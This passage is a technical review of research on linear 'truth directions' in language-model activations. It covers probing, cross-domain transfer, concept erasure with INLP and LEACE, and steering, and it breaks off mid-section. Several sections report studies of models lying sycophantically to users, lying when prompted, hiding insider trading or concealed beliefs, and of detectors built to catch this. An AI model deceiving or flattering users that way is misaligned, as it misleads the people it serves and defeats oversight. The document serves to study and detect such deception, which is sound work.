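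In plots of these activations, true and false statements separated clearly within each dataset. Whether two datasets separated along the same direction depended on the model and the layer. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in the same direction in the 70B model. Statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in the early layers of the 13B model, at right angles in later layers, and in the same direction in layers later still.

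Their explanation uses two features: truth and another that might be "close association", as between Beijing and China. Close association accompanies truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones. True statements therefore separate from false ones in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements if association dominates a layer, and in the same direction if truth dominates.

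On this account, a probe should improve when its training data includes statements and their opposites, because association then stops predicting the label. Probes trained this way did improve. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The two datasets share neither topic nor sentence structure, so this is some of the best evidence for a truth direction that doesn't depend on subject matter. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the probes may be detecting common belief rather than truth, because every statement was uncontroversial.

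### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Were these probes finding one truth direction, or one for affirmative statements and another for negated ones? Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that truth takes two directions, only one of which depends on polarity. They approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij}=\mu_i+\tau_{ij}\,t_G+\tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

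Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, and $t_P$ is the polarity-sensitive one. Among affirmative statements, the true ones lie further along $t_P$ than the false ones, and negation reverses this order. With $t_G=(1,0)$, $t_P=(0,1)$ and $\mu_i=0$, the equation gives the four activations in the earlier invented example of affirmative and negated statements.

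Bürger and colleagues fit the two vectors by least squares, which means choosing those that minimise the total squared distance between $\hat a_{ij}$ and the real activations. Each topic contributes the same number of statements. When true and false statements are also balanced, the solution is simple. Let $d_A$ be the difference of means between true and false affirmative statements, averaged over topics, and $d_N$ the same for negated ones. Then

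$$t_G=\tfrac14(d_A+d_N),\qquad t_P=\tfrac14(d_A-d_N)$$

This explains the failures on negated statements. A probe built from affirmative statements alone points along $t_G+t_P$. True and false negated statements differ by $2(t_G-t_P)$, so the gap between their average scores is

$$2\,(t_G+t_P)^{\top}(t_G-t_P)=2\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, the gap is negative and the probe tends to classify true negated statements as false, which fits accuracies such as 37%. If the two vectors are equally long, the average scores are equal. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe transfers to negated statements. The same formula fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers, with $t_P$ longer in early layers and $t_G$ longer in late ones.

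The vectors $d_A$ and $d_N$ span the same plane as $t_G$ and $t_P$, so the plane can be described equally well by one truth direction for each polarity, and finding it doesn't settle whether the model has a general direction. Bürger and colleagues prefer to describe it with $t_G$ and $t_P$ because of a third kind of statement, comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two". These separate into true and false along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, as if they had no polarity.

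The main experiments used layer 12 of Llama 3 8B and six topics: cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors and assorted scientific facts. To count directions, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and for false statements in each topic, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. For affirmative statements, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained over 60%, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to $t_G$ and 0.93 to $t_P$. Adding statements containing "and" or "or" produced no third component of similar size.

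Six topics in two polarities allow at most twelve components, and any two would capture 17% of the structure if it were spread evenly across all twelve. The two directions capture most of it, but up to 40% lies elsewhere. Part of that remainder is specific to topics, since a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities after both directions were removed.

They built a detector from $t_G$. It also fits a direction for polarity, because negated statements need a slightly different threshold, and it adjusts for statement length. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of CCS and of an ordinary linear probe trained on the same statements.

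| Test | Detector using $t_G$ | Ordinary linear probe | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics absent from training | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

On new topics, the ordinary probe does just as well, so training on both affirmative and negated statements is enough there. The advantage on lies is larger. The lie test used 26 role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent with a sales target selling a termite-infested house, each with a second version that gave no reason to lie. Llama 3 8B wrote 208 replies, and one of the researchers sorted them by hand. The 95% figure covers only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, half of the total. In the revised abstract, Bürger and colleagues report 94% for both factual statements and lies, and add Mistral-7B to the models that share the structure.

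*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the equation's assumption that true and false statements lie on exactly opposite sides of the average. The paper trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" on 16 models and found that their directions were not exactly opposite. The type of probe that generalised better gave the less opposed pair. This suggests that falsehood is more than the reverse of truth. But as Garg and colleagues' constructions showed, a probe's direction also depends on the other features it has to ignore, so the two probes needn't be exact opposites even when the model stores truth and falsehood along a single axis.

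### Minimal pairs in fourteen models

The most recent test of the two-direction account is *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), by a single independent researcher. It used minimal pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", in 14 small models from six families. Its truth axis is the direction that accounts for most of the differences within the pairs. The method requires no training, and it uses knowledge of which sentence is true only to decide which end of the axis to call "true".

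The detailed figures come from one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. An axis built from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction reached 0.95 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.42. By the formula above, a negative cosine makes $t_P$ longer than $t_G$, by a factor of about 1.6 if the two directions were equally strong. Accordingly, when the pairs included both polarities, the direction of greatest variation was almost exactly $t_P$ (a cosine of 0.96) and nearly unrelated to $t_G$ (0.16). In Bürger and colleagues' larger model, $t_G$ accounted for the most variation. This would fit Marks and Tegmark's finding that a general truth direction becomes more prominent as models get larger, though the two studies used different data.

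Vicidomini also measured how much a single axis misses, by comparing it with a linear probe free to use every coordinate.

| Data | Single axis | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The gap grows only from 0.051 to 0.062 between the first two rows. The paper takes this as evidence that truth needs more directions when a model knows less, since Qwen could complete only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly, but the increase is too small to support that conclusion with 45 pairs in the first row. The gap of 0.203 on the mixed data is much better evidence that the best direction varies with the material.

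Every sentence ended with a full stop, so the last token was the same in both halves of a pair. This detail matters for other studies too. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap between the axis and the full probe across six models shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked one-dimensional because the axis partly captured which word was the answer.

### Transfer between tasks

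The statements so far came from researchers, but users of a deployed model would like to know which of its own answers are correct. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven datasets: two of general questions, two of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of arithmetic problems. The main results are for the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B.

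Azizian and colleagues found that probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test recall of facts, but transferred poorly to and from biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the similarity was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well. When the researchers forced the probes to use few coordinates, most pairs shared under 15% of them.

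Probes with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 have a good deal in common, since two random vectors in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so "orthogonal" overstates the difference. The tests with combined data are more informative. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. A more complex classifier with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them didn't help. But one linear probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven specialised probes. So a single direction can work for all these tasks, but training on some of them doesn't find a direction that works on the rest.

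Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the usual threshold, it accepted 34% on average and far more on some tasks. The strictest method of setting the threshold reduced this to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

Other work also finds that directions for correctness differ between datasets. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions from a science exam, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. No cosine similarity exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes on 11 models reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, but probes trained on one dataset scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on another. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.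 Classification worked best with 2 to 8 directions and got worse with more.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, by Bao and co-authors, reports more encouraging results. Only some models had a consistent truth direction, and it was stronger in more capable models, especially for negated statements. In models that had one, probes trained on simple statements generalised to logical combinations of them, to question answering, and to facts supplied in the prompt.

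The two sets of results differ partly in the data used to train the probes. Bao and co-authors used plain statements labelled true or false, while Azizian and colleagues used a model's own answers. A model's mistakes in arithmetic may have different causes from its mistakes about history. A probe trained on the model's answers can do well by detecting whatever accompanies errors in one subject, such as an unfamiliar name or a long calculation.

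### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right, because a model can have domain-general and domain-specific directions at the same time, with others in between that cover a few domains. They tested this with statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example of a true statement or honest report |
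|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | An action that people generally accept, such as telling a jury the correct information |

The ethical examples come from an existing dataset. A language model wrote the others, about 1,200 of each type. It made the false versions in several ways, such as inserting "not", changing a number or swapping in wrong information, so that no single cue would identify them as false.

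Two further datasets contain lies. The first covers *sycophantic lying*, in which the model agrees with the user against its own view. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one option. A reply counted as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the expert's. In the matching honest case, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The second dataset covers *expectation-inverted lying*, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

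A separate probe was trained on each dataset, using activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct averaged over the tokens of the reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five types of truth also worked well on one another's data and on some earlier tests of deception, including one where a model hides insider trading. On the two new kinds of lie, they scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

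The researchers then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe. They conclude that domain-general directions exist but that training on one domain does not find them.

The two failures should be interpreted differently. In the expectation-inverted data, the labels are the opposite of literal truth. The probe trained on it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so reversing its output would give about 0.72. The probe had probably learned to detect literal truth to some extent, but with the sign reversed to match its labels. Its low score therefore comes more from how the labels define honesty than from a failure to detect truth.

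The sycophancy result is harder to explain away, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a model that gives up its answer because a physics professor disagrees may have changed its view instead of lying. Llama gave up its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was less confident in that answer. Ying and colleagues therefore tried keeping only cases where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5, and separately only cases where that answer was correct. The results were similar. Second, the model agrees with the user in both the lying and the honest cases, which differ in whether the user's choice matches the model's first answer. A probe trained on sycophancy could therefore score highly by detecting that mismatch, without any representation of lying.

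Probes are also less accurate on lies that a model has learned through training. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes. On lies induced by prompts in 31 models, every detector worked better in more capable models. On 13 models trained to hide a belief, both probes were much less accurate, as was a detector based on the probabilities of output tokens. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still reached 82% accuracy. This was partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to check that the models held the beliefs, which favoured beliefs that show up there.

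### Comparing probes by their scores

Azizian and colleagues found that a higher cosine between two probes went with better transfer, but only loosely (a correlation of 0.59). Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with one weighted by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

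An invented example shows how the ordinary and weighted cosines can differ. Suppose the test activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or 0.995, because their scores depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, which both probes weight equally.

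Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights in the thousands of remaining directions have almost no effect on its scores, yet they can largely determine the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets ($R^2=0.98$), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with known structure, the weighted cosine always explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine sometimes explained only 1%.

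The formula helps explain the near-perfect fit. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the expression is the ordinary correlation between those scores. If probe B classifies its own domain almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate with B's will classify that domain well too. The measure also stays the same under any change of coordinates, so Yao and colleagues' objection to comparing angles doesn't apply to it. But we can't use it to predict how a probe will do in a new domain, because computing it requires a probe already trained there.

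This weakens any inference from near-perpendicular probes to separate representations of truth, including Azizian and colleagues' inference. It doesn't affect their finding that probes for arithmetic and biology transfer badly, because they measured transfer directly.

### Sycophancy in base and chat models

Companies make a chat model by training a base model, which has only learned to predict text, on conversations and feedback. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models by testing probes for definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth on sycophantic lying.

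| Model | AUROC in the base model | AUROC in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

They suggest that this further training shifts the representation of sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't establish that the shift contributes to sycophancy, since it might instead be a result of sycophancy or a side effect of something else.

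The size of the change also depends on how the probe is trained. The figures in the table come from probes with a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main experiments. In two Qwen models, the drop from base to chat appeared only with the stronger penalty. A score of 0.74 is also weak, so even in the base models these probes would detect sycophancy poorly.

### What transfer proves

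Three hypothetical encodings show how little one can infer from transfer alone. In each, $s$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the probe is the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements in domain 1.

| Encoding | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain-1 probe's score in domain 2 | A probe that works in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared coordinate and one that reverses | $(s, 2s)$ | $(s, -2s)$ | $-3s$: always wrong | (1, 0) |
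| A separate coordinate for each domain | $(s, 0)$ | $(0, s)$ | 0: guessing | (1, 1) |
| A shared coordinate and one specific to each domain | $(s, s, 0)$ | $(s, 0, s)$ | $s$: always right | (1, 0, 0) |

In the first row, transfer fails although both domains share a coordinate. The probe relies mainly on the second coordinate because it is stronger, but that coordinate reverses between domains, as happens with affirmative and negated statements. In the last row, transfer is perfect, but each domain also has its own direction, which the test doesn't detect. Transfer tests therefore can't rule out a common truth direction when the probe fails, or additional directions when it succeeds.

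The middle row shows why a joint probe's success is limited evidence for a single truth direction. The probe (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly, but it is only the sum of two unrelated directions. Azizian and colleagues found something similar in real activations, where the sum of the seven separate probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all the data. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge this possibility. They tested their joint probe on new examples from the same domains, so its success shows that one direction can be used to read truth in all of them, but not that the model stores truth along one direction.

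A domain absent from training is a better test, because there is no reason to expect a sum of unrelated directions to work there. Results are mixed. Bürger and colleagues' $t_G$ carried over to new topics and to role-played lies, whereas Azizian and colleagues' probe for six tasks did poorly on the seventh. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. Isolating a general direction may therefore require a sufficiently varied training set. Ying and colleagues also tried removing directions one at a time and found evidence of both general and specific ones.

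### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe is trained to reduce its own errors, and the model plays no part in that training. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle who is always wrong. Someone could forecast well by reversing everything he says, but the forecasts wouldn't reflect what he believes, because he acts on his own predictions. They adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, which is the only condition that probing accuracy tests. The model must also use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be mistaken.

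Marks and Tegmark's results show that a direction can carry information about truth that the model makes little use of. They asked LLaMA-2 13B to label statements about Spanish words as true or false while they shifted its activations along each probe's direction. An effect of 0 means the shift did not change the model's verdict, and 1 means the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

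| Training data | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The three probes trained on cities classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference-of-means probe had by far the largest effect on the model's verdicts. The direction in the last row was found without truth labels and classifies true and false statements poorly overall, yet it had a larger effect than two of the truth probes when used to make the model judge false statements true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true Spanish translations are nearly always the more probable text, with a correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability.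 An intervention can therefore succeed by changing a feature that is only correlated with truth in the test data.

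## Removing directions to count them

If truth took up only one direction, removing that direction should leave nothing for a second probe to find. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, ran a test of this kind on LLaMA 7B. They paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers to make 5,918 pairs, then trained a separate linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token. The best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. They then trained a second probe on that head, requiring its weights to be perpendicular to the first probe's.

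The second probe also beat chance, although true and false answers overlapped heavily when plotted along the two directions. Li and colleagues concluded that truth lies in a subspace, not just a single direction. Rajendran and colleagues call the second probe "very informative" and restate the conclusion by calling truthfulness non-atomic. But a second probe can succeed even when true and false statements differ along only one direction.

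### Removing one probe at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already turned the search for further probes into a general procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They wanted to remove information such as gender from word vectors. The first step is to train a linear classifier for the concept and scale its weights $w$ to length 1. The second is to subtract from every vector its component along $w$:

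$$h' = h - (w^{\top}h)\,w$$

Every vector now scores zero on that classifier. The researcher trains a new classifier on the changed vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than chance. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones because the vectors no longer vary along those. Since the right angles result from the procedure, they are not evidence about how the model stores the concept.

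On GloVe word vectors, a classifier's accuracy at separating words associated with men from words associated with women fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removing directions. *Null It Out* concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) compared those 35 rounds with a single projection that removed the difference between the two groups' means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well, so far fewer directions needed removing than the number of rounds suggested.

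### Why a second probe can succeed

An invented example with two coordinates shows how this happens. True and false statements are equally common, with means (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), so the difference of means is $\delta = (1, 2)$. Both groups have the same bell-shaped spread around their means, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, so they differ only in their means.

A probe with weights $w$ and a threshold of zero classifies a share

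$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}\delta}{2\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}}\right)$$

of the statements correctly, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each group and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = (1, 0.5)$. The second coordinate has the larger difference, but it is also noisier, so the best probe gives it less weight. This probe is right 76% of the time.

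The perpendicular probe, (−0.5, 1), is right 64% of the time. It beats chance because the best probe doesn't point along the difference of means, so removing the best probe's direction leaves part of that difference behind. But the perpendicular probe adds no information that the best probe lacks, because any weighted sum of the two is itself a linear probe, and no linear probe here beats 76%. If the spread were the same in every direction, the best probe would point along (1, 2) and the perpendicular one would score 50%.

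### Removing a concept in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what has to go. They proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, as measured by its average loss, if and only if every class has the same mean. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a label with two values, their formula reduces to

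$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}(h-\mu)}{w^{\top}\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations. In the example $\mu$ is zero, and the formula becomes

$$h' = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & -0.25\\ -1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}h$$

Both group means move to (0, 0). The activation (3, 2) scores 4 on the best probe, so LEACE subtracts (4/2) × (1, 2) = (2, 4), which leaves (1, −2).

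LEACE uses an oblique projection, which measures along the probe $w$ but subtracts along the displacement $\delta$. INLP uses the probe for both steps, so it does not separate the two kinds of vector that Yao and colleagues distinguished. The table compares the methods on the example.

| What is removed | Accuracy of the best new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| The best probe's direction (one round of INLP) | 64% | 2.40 |
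| The remaining direction as well (two rounds of INLP) | 50% | 6.25 |
| The difference of means, by perpendicular projection | 50% | 4.65 |
| One direction, by LEACE | 50% | 3.75 |

Someone who counted rounds of INLP would report two truth directions, and by then would have deleted everything in the activations.

The same thing happens in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, a label with 18 values, from BERT, an early Google language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The concept's apparent location also depended on the method, because erasure damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

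Roger (2023) found a similar result for truth in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*. He trained 20 CCS probes in a row, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly across the 20. Li and colleagues followed this procedure for their second probe. On UnifiedQA, removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. But when Roger removed the difference of means instead, the accuracy of new probes fell to about 50%, whether or not they were trained with labels.

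Roger also tested untrained probes with random weights, and many of them were quite accurate. This is partly because the CCS evaluation reverses the predictions of any probe that scores below 50%. The result still suggests that a second probe can easily beat chance, and Li and colleagues showed only that theirs did.

### Why LEACE always counts one

These results don't show that truth is one direction either, because with a true/false label, LEACE removes one direction regardless of how the model stores truth. The means of $k$ classes differ along at most $k-1$ directions, which is why LEACE removed 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) builds $k-1$ into its definition of a concept's subspace. A commenter on Roger's post similarly objected that the result might be a fact about linear algebra and not about language models.

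The guarantee also covers only a probe's average loss, so a classifier may still beat chance on accuracy. Suppose three true statements score 1, 1 and −2 along some direction, and three false ones score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average zero, so a probe trained by logistic regression would give every statement the same probability of being true. Yet labelling positive scores true and negative scores false is correct for four of the six. The means also match exactly only on the data used to compute them, so a probe may still find a small difference in new data.

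### Differences that point different ways

A researcher has to split the statements into groups and compare the difference of means in each to find out whether truth has more than one dimension. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, includes a proof for datasets with two subgroups, each with its own difference of means. LEACE removes at most one direction when applied to the whole dataset at once. If the two differences are nonzero and not parallel, some linearly readable information about the label survives in at least one subgroup. Erasing the label from both subgroups requires removing as many directions as their differences span.

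Their medical example used chest X-rays, and the label to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attack on the whole dataset did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But an attack could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. *Null It Out* had similarly warned that a classifier can still recover gender among nurses even when gender is hidden across the dataset as a whole.

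For truth, the groups could be subjects or polarities. With $D$ domains whose differences of means are $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_D$, the number of directions needed to erase truth from all of them is

$$\operatorname{rank}\,(\delta_1,\ \delta_2,\ \dots,\ \delta_D)$$

In the earlier example, the differences between true and false statements were (2, 2) for affirmative statements and (2, −2) for negated ones. Their average is (2, 0), so LEACE removes the first coordinate, and a new probe trained on both groups together then performs at chance. But the second coordinate is still 1 for true affirmative statements and −1 for false ones, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements makes no errors on them, and erasing truth from both groups requires removing two directions.

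Erasing truth can take a different number of directions than *reading* it. In the same example, the first coordinate alone separates true from false for both polarities, so truth is atomic even though erasing it takes two directions. Conversely, if the differences were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), removing one direction would erase truth from both groups, but no single probe could read it in both. The number of directions removed therefore can't establish by itself whether truthfulness is atomic, though it can show whether true and false statements differ in the same way everywhere.

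A count of truth directions depends on the tasks and the wording of the prompt as well as on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) varied all three. A truth direction for factual statements appeared in early layers but separated from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) only in middle ones, while the direction for arithmetic kept developing into late layers. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction of the probes. Even within a familiar factual subject, transfer could fall to chance when a statement required counting over a list of more than two items.

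### General, shared and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used both erasure methods on the five types of truth and the lies in their datasets. In their first experiment, they used a procedure they call Stratified INLP to look for directions that work in every domain and directions that work in only one.

In the first stage, they trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction, and repeated the process. This gave five perpendicular directions, each accurate across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on the insider-trading test. They then looked for directions shared by fewer domains. They report three shared by the four types of truth other than ethical truth, and six more shared by definitional, empirical and fictional truth.

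In the second stage, they ran INLP separately on what remained of each domain and extracted four directions from each. Most of these directions were accurate in their own domain but had close to 50% accuracy in the others.

The counts mean little. The paper's appendix lists four directions where the main text has three, and ten where it has six. More importantly, the researchers decide when to stop, and INLP can keep finding probes after the first even if there is only one difference of means. All five general directions could therefore come from a single difference that the domains share. The five are good evidence for at least one general direction, which the joint probe had already suggested. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure, and say they chose it because it supplies several accurate, perpendicular directions.

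The domain-specific directions are harder to explain away. If every domain had the same difference $\delta$ and the same spread, the accuracy formula would give any leftover probe the same accuracy in every domain. So if a probe works on ethical statements but fails on logical ones, something differs between the two domains, though not necessarily the direction of $\delta$. The scores could be much noisier for logical statements, or they could all be higher, so that every statement lands on the same side of the threshold. Accuracy would then be 50% even if the probe ranked every true statement above every false one. AUROC avoids the threshold problem, and Ying and colleagues used it in their second experiment.

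### Erasing one type of truth

For that experiment, they applied LEACE to one type of truth at a time, then trained new probes on every domain. Probes for the erased type fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, the chance level expected after erasure. Probes for the other domains still classified their own data almost perfectly.

Given He and colleagues' result, this means the other domains' differences are not parallel to the erased one, since removing one would then have removed them all. The worked example doesn't weaken this inference, because LEACE removes the whole difference of means and leaves nothing of it for a second probe to find.

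A near-perfect score doesn't show that the differences point in very different directions, since a slight difference in direction is enough if the activations hardly vary along it. LEACE also removes a difference estimated from a sample, which is never exactly the true one, so some of the true difference can remain. He and colleagues showed that this remainder grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. In Ying and colleagues' data, that ratio is about seven for most of the truth types, so even two domains with identical true differences might seem distinct. One way to check is to compute the erasure from half of a domain's statements and train a new probe on the other half. If that probe succeeds, success in other domains is only weak evidence that their directions differ.

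The failures of transfer are better evidence. After an erasure, a probe trained on one of the remaining domains worked well on some of the rest but failed completely on others. The failures depended on both the type erased and the training domain. Estimation error alone would not produce this pattern, because if the true differences were identical across domains, erasure would leave the same remainder in each, and probes would transfer among them.

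A complete failure of this kind also implies that truth takes up more than two dimensions. Suppose that after definitional truth is erased, a probe for fictional truth performs at chance on logical truth, although logical truth can still be read from the activations. Then the remaining differences between true and false statements in the fictional and logical domains can't be parallel, so truth would vary along at least three directions across the three domains, counting the one already removed. Bürger and colleagues' general and polarity-sensitive directions would not be enough to describe it.

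Ying and colleagues also estimated how much of the truth signal each combination of domains shares. They modelled a probe's AUROC above chance as a sum of contributions from subspaces, each belonging to a particular set of domains, and looked for the smallest contributions that fit the data. The largest came from subspaces shared by three to six domains. This result depends heavily on the additive model, and AUROC doesn't add up in this way because it can't exceed 1. The contributions also can't be negative, so the model excludes directions that reverse between domains, as the polarity-sensitive one does. The estimate is consistent with truth directions that are partly shared between domains, but the transfer failures are stronger evidence for them.

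Some of these directions may not concern truth. LEACE removes whatever distinguishes the statements labelled true from those labelled false. If the false logical statements contain odd wording that the false fictional ones lack, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements will point in a different direction for each type, even if the model represents truth identically in both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to write most of the statements may have introduced subtle biases.

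These experiments also measured only what new probes could detect. Erasure can test whether the model itself relies on the information, if there is a control. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from the input to every layer of LLaMA 7B, which raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the increase came from losing part-of-speech information.

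## Steering truthfulness

Researchers use different tests to measure the effect of adding a truth vector to a model's activations. Some test whether the model changes which statements it labels true or false, some test whether its own answers become more accurate, and others test whether it stops asserting what it internally represents as false. A vector can have one of these effects without another, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

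### Inference-time intervention

The method that made truthfulness a standard target for steering is inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues tested on LLaMA and on Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built from it. It relies on their probes for individual attention heads and steers only the heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model writes, it replaces the output $a$ of each chosen head with

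$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, scaled to length 1, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. Multiplying by $\sigma$ makes the shift larger in heads whose outputs vary more along this direction. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 in one head and 2 in another, a strength of 10 shifts the first head's output by 5 and the second's by 20.

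On TruthfulQA, the intervention raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Strengthening the intervention made answers more truthful but less helpful, which is unsurprising because the test counts "no comment" as truthful. The directions also came from TruthfulQA questions, so the score is weak evidence of truthfulness on other subjects.

Marks and Tegmark's interventions transferred further, but on an easier task. A vector they derived from statements about cities largely reversed a model's judgments of whether Spanish translations were correct. The model only had to label a given statement as true or false, whereas answering a question correctly also requires recalling the answer.

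### General and specific directions on factual questions

Ying and colleagues tested whether the directions from their two-stage erasure procedure affect factual answers. They used Llama-8B and 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. For each question $q$, they paired the correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ taken from another question of the same type, so that one person's name competed with another's. They then measured

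$$\text{diff}(q)=\log P(a^+\mid q)-\log P(a^-\mid q)$$

with and without a truth direction added to the output of the feedforward layer in block 15. The strength was −2, presumably because their probes treat lying as the positive class.

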